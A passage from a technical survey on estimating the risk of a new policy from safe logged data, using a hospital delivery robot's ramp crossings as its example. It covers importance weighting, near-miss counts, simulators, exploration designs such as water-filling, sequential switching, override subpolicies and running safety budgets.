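Khan and colleagues also discuss monotonicity, the assumption that an outcome only rises, or only falls, along some scale. If wetter floors are never safer, crossings on damp floors give a lower bound on the risk on wet ones. The hospital wants an upper bound, which would require data from floors at least as wet, but a safe baseline usually avoids those conditions.

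The hospital can also change the policy it wants to run. Sachdeva and colleagues consider removing every uncovered action from a policy and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Plain importance weights then give an unbiased estimate of the restricted policy's value. At the junction, if the baseline always takes the corridor, the restricted policy is the baseline itself, so the hospital gets a reliable estimate only for the policy it already had. The restriction performed poorly in Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, and they suspect it often removed the best actions.

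A looser restriction, which performed much better, lets a policy put up to a share $\kappa$ of its probability on uncovered actions. But if any of those actions might be catastrophic, $\kappa$ has to be smaller than the acceptable chance of a catastrophe. For the hospital, that means one in 10,000 per episode, or about one in 100,000 at each of ten junctions, which in practice nearly forbids uncovered actions. Sachdeva and colleagues enforce their limit by checking that the average weight is close enough to 1. At such a small $\kappa$, with a ramp probability of 0.05, their guarantee for this check would require roughly 300 billion samples, so comparing the action probabilities is again better.

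In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) use logged data for the covered actions and explore only the missing ones, as few times as their method allows. The system still has to take those missing actions. If the hospital will not do that and has no defensible assumption about the ramp, it can accurately report only the worst-case range.

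### Near-misses

If harm is too rare or too serious to count, the hospital might count something milder that happens more often. Suppose the robot skids on 10% of its ramp crossings and one skid in ten becomes a fall. In 5,000 episodes, the data-collection policy would have 25 skids and 2.5 expected falls. Weighting the skids gives the target policy's skid rate, about 0.05 per episode, and multiplying by one tenth gives its fall rate, $p = 0.005$. The expected harm is a tenth of what it would be if the hospital collected 25 falls instead.

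The hospital needs fewer falls only because it already knows that one skid in ten becomes a fall. If it had to learn this rate from its own robot, it would need about as many falls as before. The rate must also be the same under the target policy. If that policy makes the robot skid mostly on wet floors, where skids become falls twice as often, the estimate will be about half the true fall rate.

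In a system-safety mailing list discussion of the RAND report, titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. From RAND's graph, he estimated that this would take one million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year. He reasoned that seat belts and air bags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal, would still be there without a human driver. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Even then, a self-driving car might have fewer minor crashes but just as many deadly ones, and a count of crashes would make it look safer than it is.

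Medicine often relies on stand-ins like these. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, designed an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, using data from that patient's initial treatment. Each day is an episode, and the harm is the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar, which they link to higher mortality. Low blood sugar, unlike death, is common enough to measure in one patient. The algorithm found better treatments with three to six months of data, and in 200 trials it never chose one that increased low blood sugar. The patients were simulated, so the trials did not test whether reducing low blood sugar with the new doses would also reduce deaths.

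### Simulators

In a simulator nobody gets hurt, so $nq$ can be as large as the analyst likes, which is why importance sampling works so well there. Biondini's example is getting at least 85 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, which has a probability of about $2.4 \times 10^{-13}$. In 100,000 simulated runs with the fair coin, he never got more than 75 heads. With a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, about 40 runs in 100,000 would reach 85, and weighting those runs gives an estimate of the fair coin's probability.

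Recent methods learn how to bias the simulation toward failures. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the environment as an adversary and train it to produce failures, then give those failures less weight to correct for their added frequency. They report less biased estimates than the methods they compared it with, using orders of magnitude fewer samples. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) gave each method 50,000 simulated samples and compared the results with a reference value from five million.

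That reference value is correct only for the simulator. If the simulated ramp has twice the grip of the real one, even a perfect estimate of the simulated fall rate will be wrong for the hospital, and no number of simulated samples will reveal the error. Checking the simulator's fall rate against reality to within 20% would take about 25 real falls. Engineers can check its components more easily, for example by measuring the wheels' grip on a wet floor or the stopping distance on level ground. But the simulated fall rate can still be wrong if the simulator combines those components incorrectly or omits another cause of falls, such as a child stepping onto the ramp.

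### Models fitted to data

A model can also be fitted to the safe policy's records instead of built from physics. For actions that the records cover, its estimate of the fall rate rests on the same few falls that importance weighting uses. It needs fewer falls in the data only where it generalizes from one situation to another, and there the form of the model determines the estimate.

Suppose the baseline policy crosses the ramp at 1, 2 or 3 kilometres an hour, with fall rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, while the target policy crosses at 6. A curve that doubles with each extra kilometre an hour predicts a fall rate of 3.2% for the target policy, while a straight line fitted to the same three points predicts about 0.8%. The curve and the line differ by at most about 0.03 percentage points at the speeds in the data, so with 25 falls at each speed the hospital could not tell which was right.

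A doubly robust estimator does not avoid this problem. Sachdeva and colleagues show that it uses a model's predictions for actions the data do not cover, where there are no weighted data to correct them. When they weakened the model by training it on fewer input features, every method that relied on it did substantially worse. They call the resulting biases "fundamentally unknown".

### Proposals that nobody carries out

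The robot could also follow its safe baseline while the target policy runs alongside and records what it would have done at every junction. People then judge these proposals. This causes no additional harm, and it works even for actions that the baseline never takes. If reviewers read the proposals from 30,000 episodes and find no dangerous one, the rule of three puts the rate of dangerous proposals below one in 10,000 episodes. If they recognise only 80% of the dangerous ones, they would need to read proposals from 37,500 episodes for the same bound.

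The calculation depends on the reviewers recognising danger when they see it. They can easily judge a proposal to drive off the edge, but a proposal to take a ramp on which one crossing in 100 ends in a fall looks the same as a proposal to take a safe one, unless they already know the fall rate. If no reviewer can recognise a certain kind of danger, they will miss all of it, however many episodes they read.

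The proposals also come only from situations that the baseline reached. Suppose there are ten junctions, the baseline always takes the corridor, and the target policy takes the ramp half the time. Their choices will usually have differed within one or two decisions. At the tenth junction, the recorded proposal shows what the target policy would do after nine corridor crossings, a history it would produce about once in 500 runs. If the brakes overheat after several ramps and the target policy then chooses badly, no reviewer will see that choice.

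## How should a safe policy vary a single decision?

Reviewing proposals only catches dangers that people can recognise, so to learn about an unfamiliar action the hospital has to let the robot try it sometimes. The usual method is a *mixture policy*, which follows the safe baseline most of the time and another policy, $e$, with a small known probability $\varepsilon$:

$$b(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0(a) + \varepsilon\,e(a).$$

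The exploring policy $e$ is usually the target policy or one that chooses uniformly at random. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) describes mixing with random choice as common practice in industry. A company that wants to keep at least 95% of its current policy's performance sends 95% of its traffic to that policy and randomises the rest.

Mixing with the target policy limits the weight for a single decision to at most $1/\varepsilon$, because $b(a)$ is at least $\varepsilon\,\pi(a)$. At the hospital's single junction, where the baseline always takes the corridor and the target policy takes the ramp half the time, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives the ramp a probability of 0.05 and a weight of 10. The earlier examples used this data-collection policy.

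A mixture is easy to run, but it may spend much of its exploration on actions that tell the analyst little.

### Sampling where the policies differ

The hospital ultimately wants to know whether the target policy is better than the baseline. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, therefore choose the data-collection policy that estimates the difference $V(\pi) - V(\pi_0)$ most precisely. Write $\Delta(a) = \pi(a) - \pi_0(a)$ for the difference between the two policies' probabilities of action $a$, and $m(a)$ for the mean squared reward of that action. With plain importance weights and $n$ episodes, the variance of the estimated difference is

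$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_a \frac{\Delta(a)^2}{b(a)}\,m(a) - \big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)\big)^2\right].$$

Only the sum depends on $b$. Nobody knows $m(a)$ before the trial, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is at most 1. Wan and colleagues replace the unknown values with a common upper limit and minimise

$$\sum_a \frac{\Delta(a)^2}{b(a)}.$$

Without a safety requirement, the solution makes $b(a)$ proportional to $|\Delta(a)|$. An action that both policies take equally often gets no samples, because its reward cancels out of the difference.

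No design is best for every possible set of rewards. Wan and colleagues prove that their design has the smallest worst-case variance, and also the smallest average variance if the designer's prior beliefs about rewards are the same for every action. In the worst case, every action's reward is as high and as noisy as their assumptions allow.

Their safety requirement is that data collection earns at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the baseline's reward:

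$$V(b) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,V(\pi_0).$$

The rewards are unknown, so this has to hold for every possible set of average rewards between 0 and 1. That is the same as requiring, for every action,

$$b(a) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0(a).$$

To see why, write $r(a)$ for the average reward of action $a$ and move everything to one side:

$$V(b) - (1-\varepsilon)V(\pi_0) = \sum_a \big[b(a) - (1-\varepsilon)\pi_0(a)\big]\,r(a).$$

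Rewards are never negative, so if every bracket is at least zero, the sum is too. But if the bracket for some action is negative, the sum will be negative and break the requirement if that action has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the design problem with three actions, here called A, B and C. The baseline takes them with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the target policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Their example has no safety requirement, but their formulas also give the results for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The variance bound in the table is for a single episode, and the last column shows how many episodes are needed for a standard error of 0.05 if the variance equals the bound.

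| Data-collection policy | A | B | C | Variance bound | Meets the safety requirement? | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.125 | Yes | 450 |
| 80% baseline, 20% target | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.827 | Yes | 331 |
| Half baseline, half target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.720 | No | 288 |
| Best safe design | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.603 | Yes | 241 |
| Best design without the requirement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.360 | No | 144 |

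The safety requirement sets minimum probabilities of 0.32, 0.08 and 0.40, which leaves 0.20 to distribute. The best safe design gives all of it to B, where an extra sample reduces the variance most. The mixture puts half of its 0.20 on C, where samples give no information about the difference between the policies, so it needs 37% more episodes. The safe design is even more precise than the half-and-half split of a standard A/B test. Running only the target policy would be no better than running only the baseline, since both have a bound of 1.125.

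### The best design for the target's value alone

If the hospital wants only the target policy's own value, $\pi(a)$ replaces $\Delta(a)$, and the sum to minimise is $\sum_a \pi(a)^2 m(a)/b(a)$. When the mean squared rewards are known, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the answer:

$$\left(\sum_a \pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}\right)^2 = \left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}}{\sqrt{b(a)}}\,\sqrt{b(a)}\right)^2 \le \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2\,m(a)}{b(a)}.$$

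The left side does not depend on $b$, and the two sides are equal when

$$b(a) \propto \pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}.$$

Wan and colleagues print this rule without the square root, as $\pi(a)\,m(a)$, which must be a slip. They offer the rule as proof that running the target policy is not optimal, but substituting the printed version into the sum gives $\sum_a \pi(a)\,m(a)$, the same value as running the target policy. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the rule with the root for rewards that are either 0 or 1, where the mean squared reward is the probability that the reward is 1.

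At the hospital's junction, the corridor earns 1 point and the ramp earns 2 unless the robot falls. Running the target policy itself gives a value estimate with a variance of 0.26 per episode. The correct rule takes the ramp in about two episodes out of three and cuts that variance to 0.015. The printed rule would take the ramp in four out of five and leave the variance at 0.26.

Both versions take the ramp more often than the target policy does. Douglas and colleagues show that the optimal policy earns more reward during data collection than the target policy would, which suits a streaming service that wants its users to keep listening. But if the outcome is harm, this means the optimal policy causes more harm than the target policy. To estimate falls at the junction, the optimal policy would take the ramp every time and cause twice as many falls per episode as the target policy. Since minimising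 variance alone increases harm in such cases, the constraints have to make the design safe.

The choice of data-collection policy can still greatly affect how much data is needed. Douglas and colleagues simulated a target policy that chose among the ten best of 10,000 possible recommendations. Collecting data with a policy that chose among the ten items with the highest estimated rewards gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 observations as uniformly random choice gave from 100,000. However, estimated rewards are noisy, and using them directly in the design increases the variance, so Douglas and colleagues recommend first pulling each estimated reward towards the average across actions.

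### Preparing to evaluate any policy

The hospital may not yet know which policies it will want to evaluate. Zhu and Kveton design for this case by making the smallest action probability as large as possible. This limits the largest weight that any future target policy could produce, which is

$$g(b) = \max_a \frac{1}{b(a)}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate for any one policy chosen in advance then has an error of at most

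$$g(b)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of episodes needed for a given guarantee grows with the square of $g(b)$.

Zhu and Kveton use the same safety requirement as Wan and colleagues, so every action again needs a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0(a)$. They start from these minimums and distribute the remaining $\varepsilon$ by *water-filling*. They raise the probability of the least likely action until it equals the next lowest, then raise both together, and continue until they have used all of $\varepsilon$. They prove that no other safe policy gives its least likely action a higher probability.

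In their example, the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The minimum probabilities are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. Raising the rarest action to 0.24 uses 0.16, and splitting the remaining 0.04 evenly between the two rarer actions brings each to 0.26. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

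| Data-collection policy | Action probabilities | Largest possible weight | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% baseline, 20% random | 0.147, 0.307, 0.547 | 6.8 | 8,600 |
| 55% baseline, 45% random | 0.205, 0.315, 0.480 | 4.9 | 4,400 |
| Water-filling | 0.260, 0.260, 0.480 | 3.8 | 2,700 |

The middle row shows the best safe mixture of the baseline and uniformly random choice. It can randomise 45% of the time, although $\varepsilon$ is only 0.2, because random choice also picks the baseline's most likely action a third of the time. Tuning the share of random choice halves the number of episodes, and water-filling reduces it by a further 38%.

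Zhu and Kveton also show that mixing the baseline with random choice is optimal in two cases, provided that the designer picks the right share of random choice. In the first, the safety requirement is loose enough for purely random choice to satisfy it. In the second, the baseline's action probabilities take at most two different values, which is true of every deterministic baseline because its probabilities are all 0 or 1.

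Something similar is true of the comparison that Wan and colleagues study. If the baseline always takes the same action and $\varepsilon$ is small, their best design divides the exploration among the other actions in proportion to the target policy's probabilities. Mixing the baseline with the target policy does the same, so at its junction the hospital only has to choose the target policy's share of the mixture. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the requirement permits a ramp probability of 0.10, and the mixture that ran the target policy 10% of the time used only half of that. More elaborate designs help mainly when the baseline already varies among several actions.

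The two methods can give the same result. For actions A, B and C above, water-filling also produces 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40. They differ when an action is rare under both the baseline and the target. Suppose the baseline's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the target's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is again 0.2. Wan and colleagues' design is then 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08, while water-filling gives 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. The variance bound for this comparison is 0.462 with their design and 0.641 with water-filling. But if the hospital later wanted to evaluate a policy that always takes the third action, the weights would be 12.5 with their design and 5.6 with water-filling.

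To compare several known candidates, Douglas and colleagues compromise by replacing the single target with a pseudo-target based on the candidates' squared probabilities. The design therefore concentrates on actions that at least one candidate takes often.

### What earlier data allow

Requiring safety for every possible set of rewards is very cautious. If earlier records show roughly how much reward each action gives, the policy needs to be safe only for rewards consistent with those records. An action's probability can then fall below $(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0(a)$ as long as other actions make up for the lost reward.

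Suppose earlier data put the average rewards of A, B and C all between 0.4 and 0.6. The most precise design takes A and B half the time each and never takes C. In the worst case, A and B earn 0.4 and C earns 0.6. The design then earns 0.4, while the baseline earns

$$0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5.$$

That is exactly 80% of the baseline's reward, so the design just meets the requirement. The variance bound falls from 0.603 to 0.360, so the hospital needs 144 episodes instead of 241. But the safety guarantee is now only as reliable as the intervals, so if they hold with 95% confidence, the guarantee does too.

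Old data are least helpful for the actions that most need testing. If the baseline never takes an action, the designer still has to allow for the possibility that the action's reward is 0.

Zhu and Kveton turn the version of the problem with reward intervals into a linear program, a kind of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. Wan and colleagues find a design, search for the plausible set of rewards under which it most violates the safety requirement, add that case to the list the design must satisfy, and repeat until they find no violation. With plain importance weights, earlier records affect only the safety requirement, because each record adds its own independent error to the estimate. If the analyst instead fits a model in which similar actions share information, earlier records also affect which actions are worth sampling, and the design can take fewer samples of the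 kinds of action that the data already cover well.

Decisions usually depend on the situation as well. Without earlier data, the safety requirement has to hold separately in each situation, such as for each type of patient. With earlier data, Wan and colleagues allow a shortfall in one situation if the design makes up for it in another. This makes the estimate more precise, but a policy that satisfies the requirement on average could be worse for some patients.

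### How the designs performed in tests

In Zhu and Kveton's simplest demonstration, the baseline chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and data collection must earn at least 90% of the baseline's reward. Earlier data suggest average rewards of about 1 for the rarer action and 2 for the other. Their design takes the rarer action with probability 0.33. The usual mixture, which follows the baseline 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, takes it with probability 0.23. This makes the widest confidence interval about 20% wider (2.085 against 1.74). Taking each action half the time would reduce the width to 1.414 but earn too little to meet the requirement. When they swapped the rewards, so that the baseline mostly took the worse action, taking each action half the time became safe.

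Only part of that 20% comes from the earlier data. Without that data, water-filling would already give the rarer action a probability of 0.28, with a width of 1.89. A mixture with the right share of random choice would give the same probability and width.

They also tested the designs on 50 random problems with 100 actions each. The mixture always met the safety requirement but was the least precise. The unconstrained design was the most precise but often broke the requirement. Their own design met the requirement and was nearly as precise as the unconstrained design when the requirement was easy to satisfy. They found the same pattern when the actions were images of handwritten digits and the reward depended on the digit.

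Wan and colleagues compared their design with the alternatives over 2,000 simulated runs. The basic test had ten actions, 500 new observations and 100 earlier ones. Their design had a lower error than both the mixture with the target and Zhu and Kveton's method, was more likely to detect that the target policy was better, and had almost no loss from violating the safety requirement. A/B tests and uniformly random choice were slightly more accurate under the strictest requirements, but violated those requirements by a wide margin.

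Safety is easier to achieve in this test than it would be in practice. Besides the 100 earlier observations, the method received a prior belief about each action, centred on that action's true average reward with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each observation had noise with a standard deviation of 3. With about ten observations per action, the data supplied only about 4% of the information about rewards, and the accurate prior supplied the rest. A hospital with a wrong prior could break the requirement without knowing it.

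### Disasters that an average-reward constraint permits

The safety requirement sets a minimum probability for each action the baseline takes, but the remaining probability of $\varepsilon$ can go to any action. The designs tend to put it on actions that the baseline rarely or never takes, which are the ones people know least about.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robot may take the ramp in one episode out of ten. If every crossing ended in a fall and earned nothing, the robot would still earn 90% of the baseline's reward, which exactly meets the requirement. At fifty runs a day, it would fall about five times a day. The calculation assumes that the worst an action can do is earn nothing. *SaVeR* (2024), which designs data collection for sequences of decisions, also defines safety as keeping the expected return close to the baseline's.

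One remedy is to include the harm in the reward. Zhu and Kveton note that the requirement can also be a fixed permitted loss. Suppose the baseline earns 1 point, the permitted loss is 0.1 points, and an untried action might lose 1,000 points each time it is taken. The safe policy can then take that action with probability at most $0.1/1{,}001$, or about one in 10,000. This protects people, but if the target policy takes that action half the time, each occurrence in the data has an importance weight of about 5,000.

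Engineers can also exclude an action that might be disastrous. To keep coverage, the hospital then has to remove that action from the target policy too, perhaps only in the situations where it is dangerous. For example, the robot could avoid the ramp on wet floors during both data collection and later use. But the engineers have to know beforehand which situations are dangerous.

A separate limit on expected cost deals with harm more directly. Chen and colleagues minimise the variance of the estimated value subject to a limit that applies in every state:

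$$\sum_a b(a \mid s)\,c(s,a) \le (1+\varepsilon)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,c(s,a),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the expected cost of an action and $\varepsilon$ is now the tolerated excess over the target policy's own cost. The target policy always satisfies this limit, so a solution always exists, and its variance is never higher than that of running the target. But the limit depends on the policy under suspicion. At the junction with $\varepsilon = 0$, it allows the robot to take the ramp up to half the time. Since more ramp crossings would reduce the variance, the best permitted design is the target policy itself. Data collection would be no more dangerous than running the target, but it would be no safer either.

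Chen and colleagues point out that a constant could replace the right-hand side, although there might then be no policy that satisfies the limit. This is less of a concern for a hospital whose baseline is comfortably below the limit. Such limits are also easy to add to Wan and colleagues' design. They are linear in the action probabilities, so the problem remains convex and standard methods can solve it reliably.

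Suppose that, in the three-action example, B causes severe harm in at most 1% of uses, A and C are harmless, and the hospital accepts at most two severe harms per 1,000 episodes. B's probability can then be at most 0.2, and the best design becomes choosing A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The variance bound rises from 0.603 to 0.675, so the hospital needs 12% more episodes, but still fewer than with the simple mixture. If the hospital knows only that B causes severe harm in at most 2% of uses, B's probability can be at most 0.1, and the bound rises to 1.08, hardly better than running the baseline alone. These variance bounds apply to the estimated difference in reward. To estimate how often B causes harm, the hospital would still need to observe enough cases of harm.

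## How can data be collected safely over a sequence of decisions?

For a single decision, following the target policy with probability $\varepsilon$ keeps every importance weight at or below $1/\varepsilon$. On a route with ten junctions, the designer also has to decide when switching between the policies is allowed.

Suppose the robot's software contains the target policy, a safe subpolicy that always takes the corridor, and a switch that puts one of them in control. The target policy takes the ramp half the time, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.

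### Switching at every junction or once per episode

If the switch makes a fresh random choice at every junction, the robot takes the ramp with probability $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ each time. A ramp crossing then has a ratio of $0.5/0.025 = 20$, and ten crossings in a row have a weight of $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion.

The switch could instead choose once, at the pharmacy, and leave the same policy in control all the way to the ward. The weight of an episode is then

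$$w(h) = \frac{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{(1-\varepsilon)\prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t) + \varepsilon\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

which never exceeds 20, however long the route.

The denominator has to be the probability under the whole mixture. If an analyst used only the probability under whichever policy was in control, the target policy's episodes would have a weight of 1 and the subpolicy's episodes a weight of 0.001. The subpolicy never takes the ramp, so its episodes lack coverage, and the expected estimate of the target policy's value would be about 0.76 points instead of 15, ignoring falls.

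The next table compares the two switches. Its last row uses the earlier example of overheating brakes. In that example, the ramp is harmless at first, but each crossing raises the risk of every later crossing by 0.2 percentage points.

| | Switch at every junction | Switch once per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average ramp crossings per episode | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Largest weight | 10 trillion | 20 |
| Mean squared weight | 13 billion | 20 |
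| Falls per 1,000 episodes, 1% risk per crossing | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Falls per 1,000 episodes, overheating brakes | 0.06 | 1.1 |

Switching once per episode and switching at every junction send the robot up the ramp equally often. If the risk is constant, they also cause almost the same number of falls, but switching once per episode gives far more information. The hospital would need about 1,900 episodes to bring the standard error of the average weight down to 0.1 this way, compared with 1.3 trillion when switching at every junction. Switching at every junction spreads the ramp crossings over so many episodes that, at fifty runs a day, the robot would cross five or more ramps in a single episode about once in 25 years. The target policy does so in 62% of its episodes.

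The disadvantage of switching once per episode is that the target policy runs unprotected in one episode in twenty. This amounts to testing it directly at a twentieth of the speed. Collecting 25 falls would take about 10,000 episodes, of which the target policy would control about 500, and running those 500 in a row would have produced the same 25 falls. With overheating brakes, switching per episode causes twenty times as many falls as switching per junction, because the brakes heat up only during long stretches under the target policy. Switching per junction returns the robot to the corridor quickly, which protects it from overheating brakes but also keeps that danger from appearing in the data.

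### What a single detour measures

A more cautious design allows at most one detour per episode. The robot follows the baseline to a randomly chosen junction, takes the ramp there, then returns to the baseline. If it does this in a quarter of episodes, it crosses as many ramps as with either switch, and the weight for a detour is only 20.

What the hospital learns from these episodes is the worth of one ramp crossing *if the baseline takes over afterwards*. In symbols this is $q_{\pi_0,t}(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ at time $t$ and following the baseline from then on. Subtracting $v_{\pi_0,t}(s)$, the baseline's own expected reward from the same state, gives the *advantage* of the action:

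$$A_t(s,a) = q_{\pi_0,t}(s,a) - v_{\pi_0,t}(s).$$

In 2002, Kakade and Langford published an identity, now usually called the performance-difference lemma, that connects these advantages to the target policy's value:

$$V(\pi) - V(\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This holds because each advantage in an episode is, on average, the reward at that step plus the baseline's value at the next state, minus the baseline's value at the current one. When we add up the advantages, the baseline's value at every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, leaving the total reward minus the baseline's value at the start.

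The average on the right is over episodes of the target policy. Single detours measure the same advantages, but only in states that the baseline reaches. The identity also holds for falls, so we can check how large the resulting error is. With a constant 1% risk, adding up the effects of the ten possible detours gives $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$ falls per episode, and the true figure is 0.049. With overheating brakes, every single detour happens on cold brakes, so the sum is 0, while the true figure is 0.0225. Collecting more single detours would not correct this error, and would make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

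The error is much smaller for target policies close to the baseline. A policy that takes the ramp with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5 makes a tenth as many crossings but has only a hundredth as many falls from overheating, because each such fall requires at least two crossings in one episode. This supports widening a policy in stages.

Allowing two detours per episode would reveal that the brakes heat up. In this example, the data would even be enough to calculate the target policy's fall rate, since every earlier crossing adds the same amount to the risk. But episodes with at most two crossings can't show whether a third adds more.

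Engineers can do better if they know how long a past choice affects the risk. If the brakes cool completely after three junctions, the risk at a junction depends only on the choice there and the three choices before it. The target policy then needs to control at most four consecutive junctions at a time, and the subpolicy can control the rest. If the heat lasts longer than the engineers assumed, the estimate will again be too low.

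### When the safe subpolicy overrides a choice

In many agents the subpolicy intervenes in response to what the main policy proposes. Let $m(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the main policy proposes action $a$, $o(s,a)$ the probability that the subpolicy rejects that proposal, and $g(a \mid s)$ the probability that the subpolicy chooses $a$ as the replacement. The denominator of the weight is the probability of the action that the robot carries out:

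$$b(a \mid s) = m(a \mid s)\big(1-o(s,a)\big) + g(a \mid s)\sum_{a'} m(a' \mid s)\,o(s,a').$$

The second term is easy to forget. At the single junction, suppose the target policy proposes the ramp half the time and the subpolicy randomly replaces nine in ten of those proposals with the corridor. The robot then takes the ramp with probability 0.05 and the corridor with probability 0.95, of which 0.45 comes from overrides. If the software logs the proposal's probability of 0.5 in both cases, every weight is 1. The estimated chance of a fall is then 0.0005, the rate for the protected robot, instead of 0.005, the target policy's rate.

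If the subpolicy always rejects the ramp in some state, the data have no coverage of crossing it from that state. On a long route, the data also lack everything the target policy would have done after the crossing, because the episode continues from the state that the subpolicy's choice led to.

The hospital can still learn something useful by logging both the proposal and the action carried out. Suppose the target policy is in control except when the subpolicy overrides it. Up to the first override, the protected robot behaves exactly as the unprotected one would. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a catastrophe before any override and $u$ the chance that an episode reaches an override. After an override anything might have happened, so the unprotected target policy's chance of a catastrophe satisfies

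$$p_0 \le p \le p_0 + u.$$

The hospital can estimate $p_0$ and $u$ by counting, without weights. This bound comes from the argument above, not from a published study.

The range is wider when the subpolicy intervenes more often. Suppose the floor is wet at one junction in ten, the subpolicy blocks the ramp there, and a dry crossing has a 1% risk of a fall. About 3.5% of episodes would contain a fall before any override, and 39% would reach an override. The target policy's chance of a fall is then between 3.5% and 43%, which is too wide a range to answer most of the hospital's questions.

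But the bound is valuable if the subpolicy intervenes very rarely and catches danger in time. By the rule of three, 30,000 episodes with neither a fall nor an override would put $p$ below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A direct test needs the same number of episodes, but a dangerous target policy would cause falls in that test, whereas with the subpolicy it would mostly trigger overrides, which hurt nobody. The robot also reaches the situations that the target policy leads to, which proposals recorded under the baseline do not cover. All of this requires a subpolicy that recognises danger in time. It can stop a robot heading for an edge, but it can't tell which ramp crossing will be the one in 100 that ends in a fall. If it blocked every ramp to prevent those falls, 99.9% of episodes would contain an override and the range would run from 0 to almost 1.

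### A running safety budget

The designs so far fix the data-collection policy beforehand. *SaVeR* adapts it from one episode to the next and allows unsafe episodes only when earlier ones have saved up for them. The paper measures safety with a score for which higher is better. Write $U(b)$ for the expected score of an episode under policy $b$. The constraint is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} U(b_j) \ge (1-\alpha)\,k\,U(\pi_0) \quad \text{after every episode } k,$$

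where $b_j$ is the policy in episode $j$ and $\alpha$ is the tolerated loss. If the baseline scores 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, every baseline episode adds 0.1 to the budget and an episode with a score of 0 uses up 0.9. Nine baseline episodes therefore pay for one complete failure.

In the hospital example, suppose an episode scores 0 if the robot falls and 1 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the constraint would not restrict the target policy, which already scores 0.951. Keeping falls to one in 10,000 episodes requires $\alpha = 0.0001$, which allows the target policy to run in about one episode in 490. This is again a once-per-episode switch with a very small $\varepsilon$. Collecting 25 falls this way would take 250,000 episodes, or nearly fourteen years.

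Within the budget, *SaVeR* tries to sample the most informative actions. Its estimator averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state and combines the averages using the target policy's probabilities, without importance weights. For one decision, the best sampling probability is then proportional to $\pi(a)\,\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. For a sequence, an action is also informative if it leads to states where rewards are uncertain:

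$$b^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,M(s')^2}.$$

Here $M(s)$ is the sum of the right-hand side over all actions in state $s$, and it is zero after the last decision. The designer works backwards from that decision. Suppose two junctions remain, the goal is to estimate the number of falls, and the robot can continue after a fall. At the last junction, only the ramp has an uncertain outcome, so under this rule the robot always takes it. At the junction before, the robot takes the ramp 69% of the time. Under the target policy, it would take the ramp 50% of the time at both junctions. The formula is exact only if each state can be reached by a single route. Where routes merge, the best probabilities depend on each other circularly, and the paper uses an approximation.

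The algorithm chooses among three policies before each episode:

- If the estimated budget is negative, it runs the baseline.
- If the budget is not negative and the trial is still in its first $\sqrt{K}$ episodes, where $K$ is the planned total, it runs an exploration policy that gathers data on how safe each action is.
- Otherwise it runs the rule above, with cautious estimates in place of the unknown variances.

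It estimates the budget pessimistically, using a lower confidence limit on the safety score. But the printed rule checks only the budget so far, not how much the next episode could reduce it. The budget starts at zero, which satisfies the rule, so the trial opens with an exploratory episode. A hospital would want to run the baseline first, until the budget was large enough to absorb the worst possible next episode.

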